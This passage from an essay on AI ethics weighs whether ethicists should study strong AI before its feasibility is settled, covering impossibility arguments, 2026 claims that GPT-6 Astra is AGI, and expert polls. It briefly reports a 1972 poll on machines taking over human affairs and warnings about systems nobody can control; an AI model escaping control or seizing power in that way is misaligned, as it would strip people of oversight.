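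King and colleagues, who work on bioethics in New Zealand, object that the argument would require ethicists to examine an endless number of possibilities. Even if only some deserve attention, ethicists would have to examine them all to find out which. This objection exaggerates the work involved. A nurse in an emergency department can sort patients by urgency without fully examining each one, and ethicists could sort possibilities in the same way. But they would need a criterion, and likelihood is an obvious candidate.

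Roache was unwilling to exclude possibilities even if they were highly unlikely. She pointed out that people had gone to court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, in case it destroyed the Earth, and argued that people would send a rescue team after a child trapped in a cave even if the child would probably not be found alive. King and colleagues reply that the lawsuit shows only that the plaintiffs took the danger seriously. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, adds that there was good reason to stop worrying, because particles from space with at least as much energy hit the planet all the time. The cave is a better example, but the rescuers know that the child exists and doubt only that they can save her, whereas sceptics about strong AI doubt that it is possible at all.

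Roache concluded that the issue of speculation was a distraction, and that ethicists and scientists should concentrate on maximising what is most valuable. She was right that speculating is not improper. But the value of studying strong AI depends partly on how likely it is, so anyone who follows her advice will still have to ask about feasibility. A low probability would not end the discussion by itself, because they would also have to consider the size of the stakes.

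### Speculation in theory and in policy

Much of this disagreement goes away once people state the purpose of their speculation. Hansson separates moral theory from applied ethics. In moral theory, an example is relevant if it falls within the range of cases the theory is supposed to cover, so butterflies can't refute a theory about how birds fly. A philosopher who thinks that utilitarianism holds for every being that makes choices has to say what it implies for a program with a million copies, whether or not anyone could build one, but a philosopher whose theory covers only human beings can ignore the program. Hansson finds unrealistic examples much harder to justify in applied ethics, which advises people such as doctors and engineers, because such examples can distract from problems that patients already have.

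The debate over robot rights is a good test of this distinction. *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing* describes how the philosopher David Gunkel answers the charge that the subject is too far-fetched. He thinks ethics should stress-test existing moral positions, partly by considering what seems unthinkable. That is a good reason to write a book about robot rights, but not to put them into law.

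An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School treats the distinction as a matter of degree. It argues that the more an author has to guess about a technology's features, the more the work should stick to theory and leave out practical recommendations. This is sensible as a default, but some practical advice needs very little guessing. For example, a government can decide that it wants to be told before anyone switches on a superintelligent machine, even if it doesn't know how the machine would work.

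The German philosopher Armin Grunwald takes a middle position. He accepts speculation about future technologies if people clarify how much anyone knows about the future they are imagining. He calls the result explorative philosophy and insists that it is never applied ethics. It includes interpreting what a vision of the future means and asking what it reveals about how people understand themselves. Given a forecast of a world without work, an explorative philosopher could separate the parts based on measured performance from the parts based on guesses. She could also ask why the forecaster considers such a world a paradise, but she wouldn't draft tax laws for it.

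Nordmann could accept most of this. He did not object to thought experiments, and said that philosophers take them seriously enough to learn from them but not enough to believe them. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, argues that Nordmann, in his later attacks on talk about the future, understands anticipation too narrowly, as preparing for what one knows may come. People also imagine futures to explore alternatives or to expose the assumptions behind other people's forecasts.

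Grunwald's "never" is harder to defend, because technologies mature. In *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, Eline de Jong (2025) lets the method change as they do. She uses a nine-level scale, devised by NASA, that runs from basic research to a product on the market. She wants ethicists to examine mainly the visions and promises surrounding a technology at the lowest three levels, and increasingly its likely effects from the fourth level up. She makes an exception for possible catastrophes. Quantum computers are still near the bottom of the scale, but they might break the codes that protect communications, so she thinks it reasonable to study that effect already. Even in such cases, she wants some sign that the technology is feasible.

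Strong AI falls at more than one level on this scale. The systems from which companies hope to develop it are on the market, at level nine, while a machine that remembers its work over the years as well as a person does would rank much lower. By de Jong's rule of thumb, this mix of levels is probably enough to justify studying the effects of strong AI, especially since some could be catastrophic.

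### Wilks on *Superintelligence*

Computer scientists have made a version of this case too. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Yorick Wilks (2019) complained that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was closer to science fiction than to a study of AI. He advised anyone who read a frightening article about AI to ask first whether its author knew anything about the technology. Joseph Weizenbaum, by contrast, had built ELIZA, an early program that imitated conversation, before he warned about its dangers. Wilks still saw a role for philosophers, and thought that Hubert Dreyfus and Daniel Dennett had done the field a great deal of good by questioning its methods.

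His more telling criticisms are about what the book says. Bostrom describes the growth of a machine's intelligence, *I*, with the equation

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*,

where *O* is the effort that goes into improving the machine and *R*, which he calls recalcitrance, is how strongly it resists improvement. Wilks dismissed this as decorative mathematics, and it does predict nothing by itself. Suppose the machine does the work of improving itself, so that *O* rises in proportion to *I*. If *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If *R* also rises in proportion to *I*, because each improvement is harder to find than the last, intelligence grows only at a steady rate. The equation is compatible with an explosion and with slow progress, and nobody could measure *R* to find out which to expect.

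Another of Wilks's criticisms has held up less well. Bostrom had imagined giving Watson, the IBM program that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, the contents of the Library of Congress, and said that the result would be at least weakly superintelligent. Wilks replied that Watson used shallow methods, understood nothing it read, and won largely because it could press the buzzer faster than a person. He thought the main unsolved problem was how a machine could represent what a text means, and noted that researchers disagreed about whether to use symbols or statistics. Companies have since trained statistical systems on enormous quantities of text that answer questions about documents far better than Watson could. Searle's question about whether such systems understand what they read still applies, but as a claim about performance, Wilks's objection lost most of its force within a few years.

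Wilks also asked why a superintelligence would keep the same goals for ever, when people change theirs, and why there would be only one. He noted that Bostrom's machines reason their way towards goals, while most AI research by 2019 was about learning from large amounts of data. He concluded that superintelligence was "highly unlikely" to come about in the way Bostrom imagined. It could still come about in some other way, which suggests a better argument for waiting than any about the burden of proof. Until engineers know roughly how to build such a machine, descriptions of what it will do are mostly guesses. Expert agreement that strong AI is possible wouldn't remove this problem, because experts could agree on that and still have no idea of the design.

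### A duty or a ban

King and colleagues come closest to wanting a ban on speculative ethics. They see a strong case for rejecting it and concentrating on current and imminent problems, but some of their own examples weaken that case. They recall that biologists once thought it impossible to clone mammals, citing a paper from 1984. Dolly the sheep was cloned and born in 1996, and ethicists who had followed such a ban would have been unprepared.

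King and colleagues also discuss a 1999 prediction by Francis Collins, a leader of the Human Genome Project, that by 2010 doctors would be using genetic tests to prescribe preventive drugs for each patient. This didn't happen on anything like the scale he expected. But the project had devoted five percent of its budget to ethical, legal and social questions, and they think this early work helped people write suitable guidelines and laws even though the timetable was wrong.

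In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) accepted that speculation is part of how ethics works, and asked for less of it rather than a ban. They wanted ethicists to check whether promises about a technology were plausible, and to hold the people who made them to account.

Nordmann's arguments do support a duty to keep stating the "if". *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* recommends that researchers acknowledge when their work is speculative, so that they don't encourage the belief that technology develops along a fixed path. The "if" has to appear in the conclusion as well as on the first page, because in Nordmann's examples it was there at the beginning and had gone by the end. That is easy when the conclusion is about consequences, such as a fall in office wages. But if the conclusion is that a government should spend money this year, the spending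 can't depend on whether somebody builds strong AI in 2040, so the conclusion has to include an estimate of how likely strong AI is instead of an "if".

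## Whether feasibility could be settled first

Nordmann wanted evidence that a technology was plausible before people discussed its ethics. A stricter version of the feasibility-first view would require experts to settle whether strong AI is possible before anyone assessed its consequences. They could do that by proving it impossible, proving it possible, or building it. People have tried all three, but experts still disagreed at the end of 2026.

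### Arguments that strong AI is impossible

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that skilled people mostly don't follow rules. A good nurse relies on bodily know-how and a sense of what matters in a situation, and Dreyfus thought nobody could write this out as facts and instructions. If he was right, machines would fail at the work itself. The usual reply is that his argument applies only to programs whose rules people write by hand, not to neural networks. Dreyfus considered networks in a later edition and thought they would need something like a human body and human needs before they could generalise as people do. He may yet be right about robots, but programs without bodies have since learned to do a lot of desk work.

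Landgrebe and Smith also deny that machines could match human performance, arguing that nobody can model the brain and mind perfectly. Rapaport's reply appeals to better mathematics, but a simpler reply is that engineers may not need such a model. Nobody has an exact theory of how a person translates a letter from French, but companies sell programs that do it well. Searle's premise that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding doesn't bear on performance.

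John Lucas and Roger Penrose start from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem covers any consistent system of axioms and rules that a computer could follow and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. For each such system, Gödel showed how to write a true sentence about numbers that the system can't prove. Lucas and Penrose hold that a human mathematician can see that the sentence is true, so she must be doing something that no computer can do. This argument does deny that a computer could match human performance, at least in mathematics. But Penrose thinks the extra ability comes from the physics of the brain, so even he leaves room for a machine that uses the same physics.

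The main reply is that the sentence is true only if the system is consistent. Mathematicians have good reason to trust simple systems, but a program that could do everything a mathematician does would be enormously complicated, and nobody could tell whether it was consistent by inspecting it. A mathematician may be no better able to judge her own reasoning, which has led her into mistakes.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. This doesn't affect the logic of the argument from Gödel, because Lucas and Penrose accept that machines can derive theorems from fixed axioms, which is what a Lean proof does, and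 the Riemann hypothesis isn't one of the sentences that Gödel's method produces.

The proof weakens a looser argument, that machines can check proofs but only human insight can find them. It is 17 million lines long, and nobody could find such a proof by trying steps at random. Either Claude has something that serves the same function as insight, or finding proofs takes less insight than people thought. Which of these is true doesn't matter for a question about performance. Still, Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, so he hasn't shown that a machine could have done it alone. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because a computer can check a proof but not whether a teacher handled an angry parent well.

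### The intractability proof

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they claim exists. Some sceptics think that no computer could produce language as people do, others that it would take a computer too long, and others that no program could learn to do it from a realistic amount of data. He found that a surprising number of arguments are about learning, even when they seem to be about something else.

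The most ambitious of these arguments comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a human-like program exists in principle, but they claim to prove that nobody can find one in a realistic time by learning from examples.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect samples of how people behave in different situations. The data contain no errors, and the engineer may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A string of *n* bits describes each situation *s*. Out of a set *B* of possible behaviours, a smaller set *B<sub>s</sub>* contains those that people might show in that situation. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed length, such that

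Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

The fraction is the chance of guessing a human-like behaviour. The margin *ε*(*n*) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. So the program only has to do slightly better than guessing, and Dr. Ingenia only has to find it some of the time. The authors reason that if even this takes too long, building a convincing human-like machine must be harder still.

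In the proof, a "fast" method is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*:

1. In a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, each sample pairs a string of bits with a single extra bit. Either some short, fast program predicts the extra bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which.
2. This problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.
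3. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Give it samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the extra bits as behaviours, and test the resulting programs on fresh samples.
4. If one of them clearly beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If repeated attempts all fail, there is almost certainly no such program. The learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.
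5. No fast method can solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so Dr. Ingenia can't have one.

Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the problem is in the third step. The samples were supposed to describe what people do, but here they come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves say that Perfect-vs-Chance has no special connection to human cognition. A method could therefore learn well from human behaviour and fail on these artificial puzzles without contradiction. Van Rooij and colleagues have shown only that no fast method learns from every possible source of data, which computer scientists had known in outline since the 1980s.

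Guerzhoy supports this by applying the proof to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The proof uses no facts about people, so ImageNet can take the place of human behaviour in it. The proof would then imply that no program can feasibly learn to label the photographs, but programs learned to do so in 2012. The same reasoning would also make it infeasible to learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the proof, published his rebuttal in 2026.

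The best defence of the proof is that Dr. Ingenia's job is easier than a real engineer's, so the real job must be at least as hard. Dr. Ingenia's job is easier in several ways, but it is also harder because it requires a method that works on every source of data. A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour contains puzzles just as hard. For example, a person with pencil and paper can scramble a message with a cryptographic procedure, and no program could learn to predict the result from examples alone. But people also write down their working and publish the procedures, and a program could learn from those. Leaving them out of the data would make the task harder than the one engineers face.

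A repaired proof would also have to account for the assumptions that engineers build into their systems. Networks designed for pictures learn about them easily, but the same design would be useless for most other data. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved there is no suitable design for strong AI, not that one exists.

Even a successful repair would mainly concern machines that behave as people do. Strong AI in the performance sense has to do the work well, and a chess program can beat every human player without playing like any of them. *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes the related point that arguments from complexity leave out how much a small advantage in intelligence can be worth. Problems that are hard for machines are generally hard for people too, and a machine only has to do better than people.

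### What the proof assumes

The fifth step also depends on the unproven assumption that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast method even when random choices are allowed (NP ⊄ BPP). The proof needs this assumption because *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) established the hardness result behind the second step using methods that make random choices, and Dr. Ingenia's learning method also samples at random. Most theorists believe the assumption, but proving it would also prove that P ≠ NP.

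In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted a different conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This said that the time needed to solve a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, grows exponentially with the number of variables. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new method takes at most about

2<sup>*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)</sup>

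steps for *n* variables. The exponent grows a little more slowly than *n*, so the time is less than exponential, but it still outgrows every fixed power of *n*. NP ⊄ BPP can therefore be true even though the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, and the proof by van Rooij and colleagues needs only the former.

The refutation matters more for how they describe their result. They say that scaling up to realistic situations would take an "astronomical" amount of resources. But showing that a problem has no fast method doesn't show how slow the best method is, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was one of the main tools for estimating that. Theorists now have less reason to be sure that the resources needed grow exponentially, though they still could, since the new method doesn't improve on existing ones for many other hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities.

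Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P versus NP became the biggest open problem in mathematics once the Riemann hypothesis was proved. He firmly believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Anyone who wants to prove strong AI impossible by this route without unproved assumptions may have to wait at least as long.

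### The argument from the human brain

The usual argument that strong AI is possible is much shorter:

1. Human brains are physical objects.
2. They do the intellectual work that strong AI would have to do.
3. If one physical object can do something, the laws of nature allow another one to do it.
4. The laws of nature therefore allow strong AI.

Someone who thinks that minds are immaterial will reject the second premise, but few of the sceptics discussed here do. Van Rooij and colleagues even grant that thinking is computation. To show that a digital computer would be enough, the argument needs the further premise that a computer can reproduce whatever the brain does, which Penrose denies.

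There is already broad agreement that strong AI is physically possible, but this settles very little about whether engineers can build it. People have known for about a century that nuclear fusion releases enormous amounts of energy in the Sun, yet they haven't built a fusion power station that sells electricity. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". The brain gives more reason for optimism than the Sun does, because it is small and light and runs on about 20 watts, while the Sun relies on an immense size that engineers can't copy. However, the brain's existence doesn't show engineers how to build one.

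Guerzhoy tries to extend the argument by considering how brains arose. Evolution is a physical process, and it produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable when P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks that anyone forced to choose should doubt that P ≠ NP, even though most theorists believe it, before accepting such an unlikely event.

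This is a good challenge to people who accept evolution and think that nothing could feasibly produce human-level language. But it doesn't help engineers much, because evolution took billions of years and a whole planet. A process can be fast in the theorists' sense and still cost far more than any company could pay. Guerzhoy also mentions a selection effect. Even if intelligent life were extraordinarily rare, any creatures wondering about it would live on a planet where it had appeared, so its existence on Earth is little evidence of how easily it arises.

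An older paper by some of van Rooij's group, *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020), questions the appeal to evolution. Choosing a good action in every possible situation is intractable in general, and the paper argues that crediting evolution with the solution only moves the difficulty from the mind to the process that shaped it. Evolution does need explaining too, but this result, like the Ingenia proof, is about a whole class of problems, and evolution only had to cope with the conditions on Earth.

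### The claims of September 2026

Guerzhoy expects that if anyone builds a system with human-level language, they will do so before anyone formally proves that such a system is possible, and even before anyone proves that the system is human-level. The events of September 2026 fit the second part of this prediction well.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) notes that Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so neither man was a neutral judge. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the magazine he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

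Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argued instead that AGI had no definition stable enough to judge the claim by. OpenAI had also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, and smarter at what. More tests of Astra could show that Walsh is wrong, but they couldn't resolve Johnson's objection until people agreed on what the tests were for. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

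Researchers who had worked on AGI for years were no closer to agreement. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years earlier, with the first large language models. Those models were often inarticulate, but people could ask them to do almost anything, and he considers generality separate from skill. Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher, thinks today's systems still don't qualify, because a truly intelligent machine wouldn't need to read the entire internet. Ben Goertzel, who helped found the field, finds that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster, though under a performance definition of AGI that seems to count in Astra's favour.

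*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. The proposals include Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for human in a typed conversation, Wozniak's test of whether it can make a cup of coffee, and Nilsson's measure of how many ordinary jobs it can do. For some of the older tests, the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had set, with success at eight to count as strong evidence of generality.

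Astra's scores were uneven. It got 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, even with tools, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Someone who cares most about mathematics could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion from someone who cares most about automating work.

A single test could also give very different results for the same system. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so it must work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7 percent when ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, connected it through standard software that treats every company's model alike. It scored 99.9 percent through an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Without the adapter, Astra presumably had to repeat reasoning it had already done.

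Both scores are valid. The lower one is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms, while the higher one is probably a better guide to what Astra can do in practice, since people who use it can keep its reasoning too. A person taking the test would also remember her thoughts between moves. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels. But ARC Prize said that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI, and it didn't claim that Astra was.

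There was also some doubt about which system people were judging. Within days of the announcement, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model stronger than Astra found the proof, and Astra helped formalise and check it. The AGI Society points out that one system's ability isn't evidence about another's. The stronger model's ability is still evidence of what OpenAI can build, which matters more for feasibility.

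*The Relativity of AGI* argues that a claim to have built AGI is undefined until someone specifies the tasks, how to weight and score them, and what resources the machine may use. This is good advice, which Brockman and Huang did not follow. The paper also proves that no computable procedure can correctly certify, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. People could still agree about a particular machine if they had agreed on the standard. Similarly, no procedure can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop, but programmers know that many particular programs do.

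### Waiting for agreement

A government that had decided to ignore the consequences of AGI until experts agreed it was possible would have received conflicting advice in September 2026 about whether to start considering them. Agüera y Arcas would have said that the time to start had come years before, Brockman that it had just come, and Bach that it hadn't come yet. Better machines might persuade Bach and Walsh, but Johnson's objection would remain until people agreed on a definition, and they have little reason to agree on one while they value different things. So a government that waits for consensus might never start, even if AGI is built.

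Defenders of the feasibility-first view can reply that they never asked for unanimity. Nordmann wanted a trend that was real or highly plausible, and a planner can have credible evidence while a few experts still disagree. This reply is fair and avoids most of the difficulties with proofs and definitions, but it means giving up on settling the question first. It also raises the practical problem of how long people will have between when credible evidence appears and when the technology arrives.

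Mathematics in 2026 gives some idea of how short that time can be. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, Gasarch (2026) recalls suggesting in May that impressive results like one by OpenAI's AI might remain rare. On 1 September he told Fortnow that he would write about AI and mathematics once AI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven with a million-dollar prize each. They agreed that this might take a while. A week later, OpenAI announced its solution to one of the seven, Navier–Stokes.

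Fortnow had also misjudged AI's progress, over a longer period. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs, and Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, admits that he failed to imagine it finding the proofs itself within five years. Two mathematicians' guesses are weak evidence, and progress in other fields may be slower. Even in mathematics, many problems remained unsolved. When OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in October, Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, noted that its AI had solved under a tenth of those it tried, and that none of the results brought P versus NP closer to being solved. But Gasarch and Fortnow know their subject very well, and anyone relying on them for a warning would have had only a week's notice.

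A more workable rule would name a capability instead of "AGI". A government could decide to review its unemployment insurance once a program can do most of the work of a payroll office for less than the clerks' wages. Walsh, Johnson and Brockman could then agree on whether a program met that condition, whatever they thought of its intelligence. But to write such a rule, officials would have to know which capabilities matter and how each would affect people, so they would need to study the consequences before such a program existed.

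## How experts have disagreed, and about what

People have polled AI researchers about strong AI since 1972. The questions and the groups polled were different each time, so the results are hard to compare, but in nearly all the polls only a small minority answered that strong AI would never arrive. Experts have disagreed much more about when it will come, how engineers will build it and how fast it will change society.

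### Polls from 1972 to 2016

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. They estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level". Michie printed the answers only as a graph. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, list its values as 1 for ten years, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. They call these percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. There is no value for "never", so anyone who held that view presumably chose "more than fifty" or left the question blank.

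The experts who said in 1972 that strong AI was twenty years away were wrong. A forecast of fifty years pointed to 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and now looks a little early but not foolish. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three quarters of the predictions had not yet failed, which is surprising in a field known for overpromising.

Michie thought there was no objective basis for such forecasts and that he could only record opinions. Even so, about half of those who answered a question on the risk of machines taking over human affairs called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

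In June 1972 Michie and nine other men met at Lake Como in Italy to discuss the dangers of machine intelligence. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the meeting, reports that they thought it "too early" to speculate about the social effects of their work, which is an early version of the feasibility-first view. The historian considers this disingenuous and thinks they were partly protecting their funding. Their motives are hard to establish after fifty years, but Michie's article shows that the group had already begun to speculate. It warns that city dwellers could come to depend on systems nobody could understand or control, and suggests auditing computer programs as a remedy.

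The largest share of "never" answers comes from a vote at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where AI researchers marked the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that founded their field. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results from the organizers. Participants voted on the earliest date at which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 who voted, 41 percent said never and another 41 percent said more than fifty years.

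The wording probably explains much of this. It echoes the proposal for the original workshop, and "every other aspect" sets a very high standard. A person who expected machines to do all office work, but never to simulate grief, could reasonably have voted "never". Only 14 percent of the 110 people who answered another question that day said that nobody would ever understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought.

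Müller and Bostrom surveyed 549 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. The questionnaire described a machine that could work in most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought such a machine would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing, assuming no major disruption to science. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

For each probability, respondents could tick "never" instead of giving a year. Two people (1.2 percent) did so for 10 percent, seven (4.1 percent) for 50 percent and 28 (16.5 percent) for 90 percent. Ticking "never" for 90 percent means only that the chance will always stay below 90 percent, so a respondent who ticked it could still think strong AI likely. Only the two people who ticked "never" for 10 percent came close to calling strong AI impossible.

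Another of their questions makes the deniers look more numerous. When respondents chose from a list of research approaches that might help, 17.8 percent ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". That is about thirty people, yet only seven ticked "never" at 50 percent on the question about dates. Most of the thirty must have skipped that question or given a date for a machine they thought no method could help to build. Some respondents evidently answered carelessly or understood the option differently.

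The sample was also lopsided. Toby Walsh, who later doubted that Astra was AGI, pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 came from the hundred most cited AI researchers, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. But the two groups gave fairly close answers, with a median year for an even chance of 2040 among the conference participants and 2050 among the leading researchers.

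A more serious problem is that sceptics may have refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus did, and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents for answers to find out whether their views differed, but only three replied, which is too few to tell.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

In March 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence poll its fellows, whom it elects for long and significant contributions to the field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 of the 193 fellows answered the poll's single question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and then asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" None expected it within 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent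 expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 percent said never.

More people said "never" in this survey than in Müller and Bostrom's, which is unsurprising because the question was about a machine far better than the best human minds. The fellows also couldn't give probabilities, so a fellow who thought superintelligence had a 40 percent chance of ever arriving had to choose between a date and "never", neither of which matched that view.

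Etzioni counted both "more than 25 years" and "never" as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so concluded, as BioEdge reported, that 92 percent of the fellows placed superintelligence beyond it. In *MIT Technology Review*, he presented this as evidence that few experts considered AI a threat.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied later that year in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about threats. Russell, one of the best-known people warning about the danger, had himself answered "more than 25 years". They also suggested that the headline could just as well have been that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligent AI inevitable.

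They were right that a distant danger can still be a danger, and that asking people for dates reveals little about how worried they are. But "inevitable" overstates the poll's result, because people who expect something after 2041 haven't said that it is bound to happen.

Dafoe and Russell also recalled that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than a day later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an expert's dismissal can go out of date very fast, but it can't show how often this happens, since people remember Rutherford's remark because he was wrong.

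Etzioni answered that he and his critics agreed that the risk should be judged by data, and that "time will tell". None of the fellows expected superintelligence within ten years, and so far they have been right. In March 2026, no machine was much better than the best people in practically every field.

### How wording moves the answers

The largest of these surveys took place in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), report answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15 percent of those they contacted. Some of the researchers estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast gave this a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. In a similar survey of 738 researchers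 a year earlier, the combined forecast reached 50 percent in 2060.

Other questions concerned when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116. This makes little sense alongside the 2047 forecast for tasks. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that outdid people at every task in 2047 would also outdo them at every job, 69 years before the second forecast. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because respondents to both questions were told to consider only what would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

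Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they point to differences in how they asked the questions. Before the question on full automation, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automatable, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a similar gap in an earlier survey, which 352 researchers answered in 2016.

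Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the RAND Corporation, make this gap look more reasonable than it is. They say the first question was about a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical person, but that was Müller and Bostrom's definition. Grace and colleagues used "every task". A long wait between "every task" and "all occupations" is harder to understand than one between "most professions" and "all occupations".

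Even for the same definition, respondents' dates depended on how the question was asked. Half were given three probabilities and asked for the years, and the other half were given three years and asked for the probabilities. For machines that beat people at every task, the first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. A planner looking for the experts' date could have found 2040, 2057 or 2116 in the same survey.

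The survey also can't say how many researchers thought strong AI would never arrive. To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve *F<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) to each person's three points, giving that person's probability that the machines would exist by year *t*. They then took the average,

*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σ *F<sub>i</sub>*(*t*),

and looked for the year in which it reached 50 percent. They used gamma distributions, whose curves all approach 100 percent if one waits long enough. This is a convenient way to summarize dates, but it treats even the firmest sceptic as someone who expects strong AI eventually.

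Some of the forecasts have already failed. The respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel twenty years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. By the end of 2026, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel published its first results in November 2025. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the panel put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at about 81 percent or more, while another quarter put it at 30 percent or less. AI solved one ten months later, so many experts had been too cautious, at least about mathematics.

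### What the experts disagree about

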